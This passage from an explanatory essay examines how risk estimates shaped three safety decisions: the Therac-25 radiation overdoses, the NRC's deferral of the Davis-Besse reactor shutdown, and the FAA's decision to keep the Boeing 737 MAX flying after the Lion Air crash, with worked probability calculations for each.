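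AECL's technical support supervisor replied, with two pages of technical reasons, that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage. He added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the additional safety devices and the letter in which AECL claimed a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. The machine stayed in use, though AECL should have treated the injury as evidence against its estimate.

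The statement about similar injuries was wrong, since AECL already knew about Hamilton. According to Huff's history, AECL also learned of the Georgia injury in November 1985, when the patient sued, but Leveson and Turner report that AECL itself gave the date as about March 1986. Even an honest count would have meant little, because hospitals told manufacturers of only about half of their problems with devices, according to a 1986 study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The study also found that 99% of injuries caused by medical devices never reached the FDA.

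### Testing for an electric shock

The Therac-25 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only a risk above about 0.6% per patient. On 21 March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, quickly corrected the entry and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. It showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the actual dose was too high for the radiation detectors to register. The machine often paused, so she pressed the key to proceed.

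The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He died of complications five months later. The day after the accident, the clinic stopped using the machine so that it could be tested. Two AECL engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the malfunction and failed. One reportedly said that the machine could not give an overdose, and they suggested that an electrical fault might have caused the accident.

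An independent engineering firm then examined the machine thoroughly and found that it did not appear capable of giving a patient an electric shock. The firm seems to have been competent and was probably right, but its task was to test AECL's preferred explanation, so it had no reason to look at the software. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory, which showed that the machine delivered the right dose when it worked normally. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

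The firm's negative result should have made an overdose look more likely. If the staff had initially put the chance of a shock at 80%, of an overdose at 10% and of some other cause at 10%, ruling out a shock would have raised the chance of an overdose to 50%. But AECL had told them that an overdose was impossible, and if they had started with its chance at zero, ruling out other causes could not have raised that estimate.

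Four days after the machine returned to service, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, and a second patient received an overdose and died three weeks later. Hager immediately took the machine out of use again and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the malfunction depended on how fast she edited the entry, and after some practice Hager could produce it at will. When an AECL engineer said that he still could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine, compared with the 180 rads prescribed for the first patient.

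Hager found the trigger without access to the source code. AECL later explained to the FDA what had happened inside the program. One part read the operator's entry and then took about eight seconds to set the magnets. If she corrected the mode during that time, this part missed the change and kept the settings for X-rays, while another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software apparently did not check whether the magnet settings matched the turntable position. The patient then received a beam strong enough for X-rays with no filter in the way.

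A turntable sensor might not have prevented this, because the turntable was in the position the corrected entry required. The sensor would have been more useful against the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, when a different error let the electron beam come on without the device that spreads it to a safe concentration.

### The FDA, the users and the source code

AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986. The FDA declared the machine defective and required a corrective action plan. As an interim measure, AECL sent clinics a notice recommending that they remove some keys from the keyboard. The FDA thought the notice too vague and in May made AECL send a clearer one explaining the defect and its hazards. AECL and the FDA exchanged information and revisions for the rest of the year, while clinics continued to treat patients under AECL's interim instructions.

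By this time everyone involved knew that a software error could cause an overdose, but the plan was directed mainly at the error found in Tyler. The second Yakima accident made the FDA ask what else might be wrong. In an internal memo of February 1987, the head of its radiological products division wrote that his staff could not find every possible software failure. He thought it reasonable to expect the plan to correct the Tyler fault, but he did not have the same confidence in the system as a whole. His staff had not yet been able to evaluate AECL's fix for the Yakima error.

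On 10 February the FDA told AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment until an approved plan was complete. A clinic could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk. The Canadian government issued similar instructions, and AECL wrote to its customers on 20 February. Huff notes that the FDA could recommend a recall but not order one. The FDA's advice came after the sixth overdose and lasted until August.

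The clinics had formed a users' group, which met AECL and the regulators in March 1987. Its members asked for an independent evaluation of the software, access to the source code and a printed record to help diagnose faults. AECL's quality assurance manager answered that an independent evaluation "might not be possible" and that users would not get the code. He said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them. AECL had tested its corrections without documenting the tests. The users could still judge the hardware and drew up a prioritised list of changes, three of which AECL had added to its plan by July. By then Halifax had installed an additional radiation detector on its own. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, it was the users who found the problems and forced AECL to respond.

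The FDA had more access than the users, but it worked largely from AECL's descriptions and test results. One reviewer noticed that the data AECL submitted to prove that the editing fix worked showed the opposite. AECL's manager checked and said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and AECL agreed to repeat the test. In July the manager ranked software documentation as a lower priority, and the FDA did not receive any for more than a year.

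### Interlocks that did not depend on the computer

The FDA had approved the plan in May 1987 on several conditions, including an independent safety analysis. In the new analysis, AECL used a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, citing the machine's history. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the new rate was 25,000 times the higher of them. It implies about two software failures a year across eleven machines each used for 2,000 hours a year, which is the same order of magnitude as the six overdoses in 20 months. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, objects that using one rate for every kind of software error is like assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car.

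In her retrospective article *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argued that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a specific software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. She also reported that in every software accident she had studied over 30 years, a risk assessment had persuaded managers that the accident could not happen. Because she was studying accidents, this does not show how often such assessments are wrong. Her argument about fixing the flaw is stronger, but it does not address the period when AECL was still working on the repair. Clinics had to decide whether to keep treating patients during that time, and a rough failure rate could have helped them.

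AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code for the most hazardous functions. Unlike the users, the consultant could read the software, and found no path through it that would spread the electrons or select the beam's energy incorrectly. But the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection could give little confidence that these two functions were reliable. In 1983, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. It now decided to back up both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

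In February 1987, AECL had announced a separate hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and cut off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit protected patients whether the unsafe level came from a broken part or an undiscovered programming error. Miller, an FDA official, wrote later that year that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

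AECL expected to finish the corrective action plan by the end of August 1987, when the advice against routine treatment ended. It scheduled all the hardware changes from the new safety analysis for completion by mid-1989. The eleven machines stayed in service after the refit, and Huff knew of no further accidents with them.

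## Davis-Besse: seven more weeks of operation, 2001–2002

Unlike the FDA in the Therac-25 case, which could only advise clinics to stop treating patients, the NRC could order a reactor to shut down. In November 2001 it had drafted such an order for Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, and had made its own estimate of the risk of waiting. But it let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, seven weeks past the deadline it had set for an inspection. Less than three weeks after the shutdown, the operator found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The fullest account is GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the congressional audit office with an appendix by three nuclear engineering professors it hired as consultants.

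### How a cracked nozzle could drain the reactor

Davis-Besse cools its fuel with water at about 600 °F, kept at roughly 150 atmospheres so that it doesn't boil. The reactor vessel's lid, called the head, was made of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining, and was 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, or nozzles, passed through it, most of them for control rods. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, which resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under stress in hot reactor water.

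An axial crack runs along the nozzle and lets coolant seep out. A circumferential crack runs around the nozzle, and if it grows far enough, the nozzle snaps and the pressure throws it out of the head. Coolant then escapes through a hole two to four inches wide. Emergency pumps have to keep the fuel covered to prevent the core from melting, and operators have to set up and start some of those pumps correctly.

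The NRC had known about cracks in alloy 600 since the 1980s but saw no immediate danger, because the cracks were axial and grew slowly. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large circumferential ones. The NRC and the industry then ranked the country's 69 pressurised water reactors by their similarity to Oconee, and Davis-Besse was among the dozen that had known cracks or were highly susceptible to them. In August the NRC asked the operators of these reactors to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or justify a later date. Only two asked for more time. D.C. Cook 2, in Michigan, got two extra weeks because it had stood idle for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut down for refuelling on 31 March 2002.

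### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

Babcock & Wilcox, the vendor of Davis-Besse's reactor, had built six others of the type. All six had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. The reasoning behind the rule of three can also give a lower bound on a risk when every case examined has had the problem. If fewer than about 61% of such reactors had leaks, the chance of finding leaks in all six would be below 5%.

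FirstEnergy's own data also suggested that Davis-Besse had leaking nozzles. The company counted 16 leaking nozzles in 15 reactor-years at five of the sister plants, or about 1.1 per reactor-year. Davis-Besse had last refuelled in April 2000, so at that rate it would have developed about 1.8 new leaks by the end of 2001. If leaks occur independently, the chance of no new leaks was about one in six. That figure is rough because leaks probably cluster in certain plants. But FirstEnergy itself estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely.

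The plant's operating rules allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding any. NRC officials decided that evidence from other plants and the manager's admission were not enough to enforce this rule, and they wanted direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse. GAO called this a Catch-22, since nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running, and the NRC would not stop the reactor without an inspection result. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that an agency with this standard would probably never order a shutdown.

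In its comments on a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) said that no one had raised a legal objection to the order it drafted, and that it had not withheld the order for lack of a legal basis. Yet the head of its reactor office had told the agency's Inspector General that it was legally difficult to write an order without being certain that cracks existed. Both statements can be true. The demand for proof ruled out the simplest way to order a shutdown, but the NRC eventually drafted the order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist, which did not require it to prove a leak.

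It still distorted the decision. Officials required certainty about the leak before they would shut the plant down, but they accepted an estimate of the chance of an accident as a reason to wait.

### The estimate, step by step

The NRC needed to know how often a nozzle would break off and how likely core damage would be if one did. FirstEnergy estimated both. To estimate how often a nozzle would break, it started with the 1.1 leaks a year, allowed for the chance that past inspections would have caught a leak, and calculated how fast the remaining cracks would grow. The result was 2.58 × 10⁻³ breaks a year, or about one every 390 years.

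The NRC did not accept this figure. It gave FirstEnergy no credit for its 1998 and 2000 inspections because the records were too poor. With less credit for inspections but the same rates of crack growth and failure, the frequency rose to 3.4 × 10⁻², 13 times FirstEnergy's figure. An NRC analyst then lowered it to 2.0 × 10⁻², or one in 50 years. By 2004, the best explanation the agency could give GAO's consultants was that the lower number reflected "best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics", meaning that the analyst had replaced a cautious assumption about cracks with a mid-range one.

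For the second number, the NRC used FirstEnergy's estimate that a broken nozzle would lead to core damage with a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻³, or one in 370. The estimate had some independent support, because a national laboratory in Idaho had calculated 2.5 × 10⁻³ for the NRC. Almost all of the laboratory's figure came from the possible failure of the pumps that return spilled coolant to the reactor. Debris might have clogged those same pumps, and the NRC had let the repair of that flaw wait too.

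Multiplying the two gives the added frequency of core damage:

2.0 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one in 18,500.

The extra operation, from 31 December to 16 February, lasted 47 days, or 0.13 years. The added probability of core damage during that time was therefore

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.13 ≈ 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 143,000.

The NRC's published figure, however, is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000. GAO explains the difference in a note to its reply to the agency. NRC staff treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gave 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, and then reduced this to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC said the reduction accounted for uncertainties, but uncertainty is normally a reason to report a range, and it is hard to see why it should lower the estimate.

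None of these adjustments is large by the standards of nuclear risk assessment, but every change the NRC made after correcting for the inspections lowered the estimated risk. With the frequency of 3.4 × 10⁻² and the actual length of the delay, the result would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the published figure.

### Which limit applied

The NRC had no threshold for deciding whether to shut down a plant in this situation. It instead used its guidance for changes to a plant's licence, and officials later told GAO's consultants about other guidelines they had apparently consulted.

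| Guideline | Level | NRC estimate for Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, changes to a licence | Generally refused above 10⁻⁵ a year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| NRC, temporary relaxation of operating rules | Acceptable up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in total | 5 × 10⁻⁶ published, 7 × 10⁻⁶ by simple scaling |
| Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body | Not allowed above 10⁻⁵ in total | 5 × 10⁻⁶ published, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ before the reductions |

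According to GAO, the estimate was more than five times the NRC's level for a licence change and ten times its level for a temporary relaxation. The industry guideline would have permitted the published risk if FirstEnergy took steps to manage it, but not the risk before the reductions. Davis-Besse's normal core damage frequency was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so by the NRC's calculation the nozzles roughly doubled it.

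The NRC objected that GAO had misstated its estimate. It said 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was an intermediate step that would apply only if the reactor ran for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had considered. The added risk lasted seven weeks, so the NRC put the increase averaged over a year at about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which it considered acceptable. It also called the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ irrelevant, because that limit governs how long equipment can be out of service and exists to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours. The arithmetic supports this explanation of the limit's origin, since a frequency of 10⁻³ a year for five hours gives about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

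The NRC was right that seven weeks of a hazard are less dangerous than a year of it, but it averaged the risk by counting the added risk as zero for the rest of the year. That works for 2002, when an inspection would end the hazard in February, but not for the 12 months before the shutdown, because the reactor had been running with the same uninspected nozzles throughout the autumn. Over those 12 months the average may have been close to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. Even the NRC's average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year fell in a range where, under its guidance, the risk criterion is only marginally met and further analysis is needed.

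GAO found no evidence that the NRC had adopted this reading before February 2004, by which time GAO's consultants had challenged the estimate. Several of the NRC staff involved said that the risk figure they had used was relatively high, and the consultants suspected that staff had confused a yearly frequency with a total probability. Because the NRC had not set a threshold beforehand, it could still argue more than two years later about which limit its estimate had to meet. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, saying that existing rules covered most cases and that its senior managers should judge the unusual ones.

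### The order and the compromise

In mid-September 2001, NRC staff tested FirstEnergy's plan against the five safety principles in the licensing guidance. They concluded that Davis-Besse met the existing inspection requirements but failed the other four principles. They could not confirm that it kept enough layers of protection or enough safety margin, that the added risk was small, or that anyone was monitoring the nozzles adequately. The agency then drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection. By 2004 it had issued only one shutdown order to an operating plant, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

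At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 °F to 598 °F, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling after an accident, and to bring the refuelling shutdown forward to 16 February.

The lower temperature was meant to slow the cracking, but one NRC official described such measures as "window dressing", because a change of seven degrees would do little to a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the operator would make a significant difference. The Idaho laboratory's calculation included a probability of 10⁻³ for operator error. If that error simply adds to the other causes, an operator who never made a mistake would have cut the chance of core damage after a nozzle failure by about 40%. The NRC later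 learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other regular duties. Only the earlier date was certain to have an effect, since it reduced the time past the deadline from 90 days to 47.

On 28 November, Brian Sheron, the key decision-maker at the NRC, asked his staff whether they could accept operation until 16 February. Three of them objected. According to GAO's consultants, he then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did. An engineer could now object only by claiming that the plant was unsafe, which was very hard to show without an inspection. Within days the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer and abandoned the order. It did not give its reasons in writing until December 2002.

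Officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of how much the risk estimate had influenced them. Some said they had relied on it heavily, and one reported ignoring it. Another said he had favoured the order because he thought the data on cracking were too weak to support any risk estimate. The consultants judged that nobody would ever know the estimate's exact influence but that it had clearly played an important part.

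The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The NRC disputed this. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the denial, but this is weak evidence either way because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. GAO's consultants also reported significant financial pressure from the plant, though they noted that nobody had presented a cost-benefit analysis, and they considered the original deadline of 31 December arbitrary.

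A rough calculation suggests how an official who believed the risk estimate could have thought an early shutdown wasteful without meaning to favour the company over the public. During the plant's refuelling in 2000, FirstEnergy paid $23 million for replacement power over 42 days, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, a separate two-week inspection in December would have cost nearly $8 million in replacement power alone. With a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage, an accident would have had to cost about $1.5 trillion for the shutdown to be cheaper.

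### The cavity

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor head. Operators dissolve this acid in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles, about as many as NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March 2002, it also found a cavity where the acid had eaten through all six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick and not designed to hold pressure, was still holding back the water, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

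NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so the seven-week deferral did not cause it. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. This means the reactor probably ran for those seven weeks with little more than the lining in place at that spot.

Later calculations and tests suggested that the lining had come closer to bursting than FirstEnergy first estimated. The reactor operated at 2,185 pounds per square inch. Structural Integrity Associates, a FirstEnergy contractor, calculated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000, and FirstEnergy concluded that a rupture was not credible. In early 2003, an internal NRC memo cited calculations from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the cavity could have withstood twice the operating pressure and had at least 12 months left. Later that year, Oak Ridge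 cut a similar cavity into a spare reactor head and tested it to destruction. The lining ruptured at 2,700 pounds per square inch in one test and at 2,000 in another, which was below Davis-Besse's operating pressure.

In May 2004, the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for two to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed. It warned that the cracks in the lining and the rates of corrosion were poorly understood. If FirstEnergy had kept its original shutdown date of 31 March, the reactor would have run for six weeks past 16 February.

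In February 2003, the NRC rated the degradation at Davis-Besse "red", the most serious of its four grades, and raised its estimate of the frequency of nozzle failure to 3.0 × 10⁻² a year. Multiplying this by FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that a nozzle failure would lead to core damage gives a core damage frequency of about 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, not far above the estimate of November 2001. But this covers only nozzle failures, and in early 2004 the agency still could not give GAO's consultants an estimate that included the risk from the cavity during the seven weeks.

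The missing term could easily have been larger than the entire original estimate. If the emergency pumps would have coped with a burst lining as well as with a lost nozzle, a one in 540 chance of a burst during the seven weeks would have doubled the published risk, and a 10% chance would have made the total more than 50 times as high. The consultants thought that a proper analysis would have clearly shown the need for a prompt shutdown. GAO itself did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time and the absence of an accident, but it did question how the NRC had reached it.

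### What the model left out

The NRC's model covered circumferential cracks that could break a nozzle. It left out axial cracks, which rarely break nozzles, although leakage from them was probably the main cause of the cavity. It also left out corrosion. Staff knew that coolant leaked from valves and flanges and perhaps from cracks, but they expected the hot water to flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder.

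GAO's consultants argued that the NRC should have recognized the risk of corrosion. Acid in leaking coolant becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates, and coolant leaking past a cracked nozzle had to travel six to eight inches along the steel before it reached the open air. In tests, acid dripping onto carbon steel at 600 °F had eaten away about four inches a year. At that rate, the reactor head would have lasted 18 months. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had published results of this kind in 1998. An NRC official said the agency had not considered them because the institute had not formally submitted them. The institute explained that the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

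The NRC acknowledged in an internal memo of December 1994, several years after French operators had begun to report leaks in alloy 600 nozzles, that leakage through a crack could corrode the head. Some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, so the agency did not regard cracking as a short-term problem. Its model for Davis-Besse seven years later still had no term for corrosion.

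In its defence, the NRC cited the six sister plants, where leaking nozzles had left small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion. The agency also understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head at Davis-Besse. The evidence from the sister plants was real, but it applied only to plants with similar maintenance. At Davis-Besse, workers had left some of the acid on the head because the restart schedule limited their cleaning time. They also had to work through 18 openings of five by seven inches, and FirstEnergy had put off improving this access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. GAO doubted that even a clean head was enough protection, since the manufacturer Westinghouse had measured rapid corrosion in 1987 without any caked acid.

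The NRC also did not calculate how uncertain its estimate was. It told the consultants that its results were accurate to within a factor of two or three but gave no basis for this. FirstEnergy's estimate of how often a nozzle would break had differed from the NRC's first estimate by a factor of 13, even though both used the same crack growth rates.

### A check made with the operator's numbers

The NRC's check produced a final frequency for a broken nozzle nearly eight times FirstEnergy's, and the threat of an order brought the inspection forward by six weeks. But the NRC took the crack growth and failure rates, the chance of core damage and the description of the head from FirstEnergy. Its check therefore only partly re-estimated the risk of the accident that FirstEnergy had chosen to model, and correcting the inputs could not have revealed a different accident.

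Checking the arithmetic in FirstEnergy's own calculation would have achieved little. Its contractor Framatome had estimated the chance of missing a leak at between 6% and 11% per inspection, but FirstEnergy used 5% throughout without saying why. Correcting this would have raised the calculated frequency of a broken nozzle by about 2%. FirstEnergy made a more serious mistake by leaving out the four nozzles at the centre of the head. It did so because an analysis by Structural Integrity Associates, the firm that later calculated the strength of the lining, suggested that they would not develop circumferential cracks. Three of the four had cracks right through the wall, and one of those three also had a circumferential crack.

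The NRC had a more independent source. William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory had estimated how many nozzles would be cracked, how large the cracks were and how fast they would grow, then simulated the time to failure. According to GAO's consultants, the agency apparently set his analysis aside as preliminary, although NRC documents name him as the source of a probability that does not match his results. His work would have been a better check on the frequency of broken nozzles, but it would not have revealed the corrosion, because he too was asked about cracks.

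Observations at the plant could have revealed the corrosion, and some did not require a shutdown. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also caught rust particles. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling show rust-coloured acid on the reactor head. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown them to an NRC inspector at the plant. The inspector did not remember this but said he would not have recognised their significance.

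The NRC put much of the responsibility on FirstEnergy, because the law requires operators to give the agency complete and accurate information. Its task force found FirstEnergy's answers to the August 2001 request inconsistent with what investigators later learned, and thought better answers might have revealed the damage a few months earlier. GAO replied that NRC officials already knew some of the missing facts and could have asked for the rest. The NRC staff had found the records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections too poor to rely on, so they raised the frequency of nozzle failures in the model. They did not independently review what those inspections had found on the head.

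## Boeing 737 MAX: a high official estimate and no grounding, 2018–2019

The FAA's own risk estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX was alarmingly high, unlike the low estimate on which the NRC let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and five weeks later FAA analysts estimated that the flaw behind the crash would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a repair, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They harshly criticize both Boeing and the FAA, but they quote internal records and interviews at length, so readers can check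 much of their argument.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the aircraft stalls. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the cockpit, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly.

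Boeing expected pilots to handle such a failure by following the procedure they had already trained on for a runaway stabiliser, in which the small horizontal wing at the tail moves on its own and tilts the aircraft. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to the committee's preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. On 7 November the FAA issued an interim emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines. It required airlines to tell their pilots about the procedure for regaining control, but did not mention MCAS. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA the following August, later told Congress that by 7 November the agency had already decided that the permanent fix would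 be a change to MCAS.

### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

The FAA assesses flaws in airliners already in service with a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). A later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out the steps. The analyst first estimates how often the fault occurs and multiplies this by the fleet's total flying time, which gives the expected number of faults. Multiplying by the chance that a fault ends in an accident gives the expected number of accidents. The last step is to multiply by the number of people on board and the share of them who would die. For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the first two steps amount to

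expected accidents = N × T × f × c,

where N is the number of aircraft, T the years each one flies, f the yearly rate of the fault per aircraft and c the chance that the crew fails to recover.

The FAA completed its analysis of MCAS on 3 December 2018. Its analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years and a 1% chance that a crew would fail to respond correctly, even with the directive in force. They also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, along with five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft. They estimated slightly more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, or about 190 per crash.

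If all 4,800 aircraft fly for the full 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes at a 1% failure rate require 1,500 sensor faults, so the fault rate f is about 0.0104 per aircraft per year, or one fault per aircraft every 96 years. This reconstruction is rough, since TARAM analysts normally count flight hours, but it is enough to work out what the same estimate implied for a shorter period.

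### The risk before the repair

The House committee points out that 15 crashes in 30 years is one every two years. That rate is an average over the life of the fleet, which was still small in December 2018. Airlines had about 240 MAXs when the Lion Air aircraft crashed and 387 by the following March. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the fleet would have averaged about 400 aircraft from December to July and accumulated about 233 aircraft-years. At one sensor fault every 96 aircraft-years, the fleet would have had about 2.4 faults in that time, and 0.024 crashes if 1% of crews failed to handle them.

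By the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the repair was about one in 40. This is much less alarming than 15 crashes, and it is a fairer number for judging the decision because nobody proposed to leave MCAS unrepaired for 30 years. It is still a high risk to accept knowingly, about 5,000 times the probability of core damage that the NRC had published for Davis-Besse, although core damage could have been a far larger disaster.

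The figure also depended on Boeing finishing the repair on time. On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that it would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA gave Boeing until July 2019. In September 2020 the MAX was still grounded, partly because of other problems found since. If the aircraft had kept flying during such a delay, each month would have added more risk than the last, because Boeing was delivering about 35 aircraft a month.

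### The case for the directive

Dickson defended the FAA at a congressional hearing in December 2019. According to Aerospace America (2019), he said "immediate aggressive action was being taken" and that the agency had believed the directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. He added that work on the software had begun right after the first accident.

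Boeing told FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, that its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions. It also pointed out that an FAA review board had judged the directive and Boeing's guidance to pilots sufficient until the software was ready.

This defence has some merit. The FAA had acted within days, and its directive addressed the step on which survival depended and cost much less than a grounding. But the directive's value as an interim measure rested almost entirely on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

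Dickson also argued at the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash at the time. He later contradicted this in written answers, acknowledging that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The title of the analysts' 11 December 2018 presentation to the review board referred to MCAS responding to an angle-of-attack sensor that had "failed high".

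### One crew in a hundred

The 1% failure rate describes human behaviour, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, found no mechanism in TARAM for properly assessing how reliably crews perform. When FAA analysts lacked data on the chance that a fault would lead to an accident, they mainly used engineering judgement. Boeing's agreement with the result was weak support, because Boeing used the same method and gained from the deferral.

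FAA guidance holds that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and he judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

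One slow response was a good reason to test more crews, though it doesn't establish a failure rate. By the rule of three, the FAA would have needed about 300 crews, all successful, to show that fewer than 1% would fail. It would have needed far fewer to discover that the assumption was badly wrong. If half of all crews fail, a test of five has a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

The Lion Air crash gave reason to doubt the 1% figure. If deliveries rose steadily from May 2017, the fleet had flown about 170 aircraft-years by the time of the crash. At the FAA's rate, that was long enough for about two sensor faults, and one had already killed everyone on board. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against the 1% figure, because the FAA would not have made the calculation without a crash. Still, anyone who accepted both the fault rate and the 1% had to believe either that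 the first crash was very bad luck or that the directive had made crews far more reliable.

On 17 December, six days after the review board met, Boeing presented its work on certifying MCAS to the FAA. It acknowledged that it had identified a wrong reading from a single sensor as a possible failure but had relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it. It had also assumed that repeated activation would be no worse than a single activation. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the rules, and an FAA office reached the same conclusion in a draft review dated 8 February 2019.

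On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Faulty sensor data had again triggered MCAS, and the crew could not regain control. The FAA's figures imply about 1.1 sensor faults across the fleet in the four months between the directive and the crash. The table shows what this fault rate implies at different crew failure rates.

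| Share of crews that fail to recover | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash from 3 December to 1 July | Chance of a crash from the directive to 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 150 | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 750 | 70% | 43% |

A crash by 10 March was about 40 times as likely if crews failed to recover from 50% of sensor faults as if they failed to recover from 1%. One accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, and sensor faults may have been more common than the FAA thought, with many crews recovering from them. Even then, the FAA would have underestimated the risk, because the expected number of crashes depends on the rate of sensor faults multiplied by the rate at which crews fail to recover.

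### Who saw the estimate, and what it could trigger

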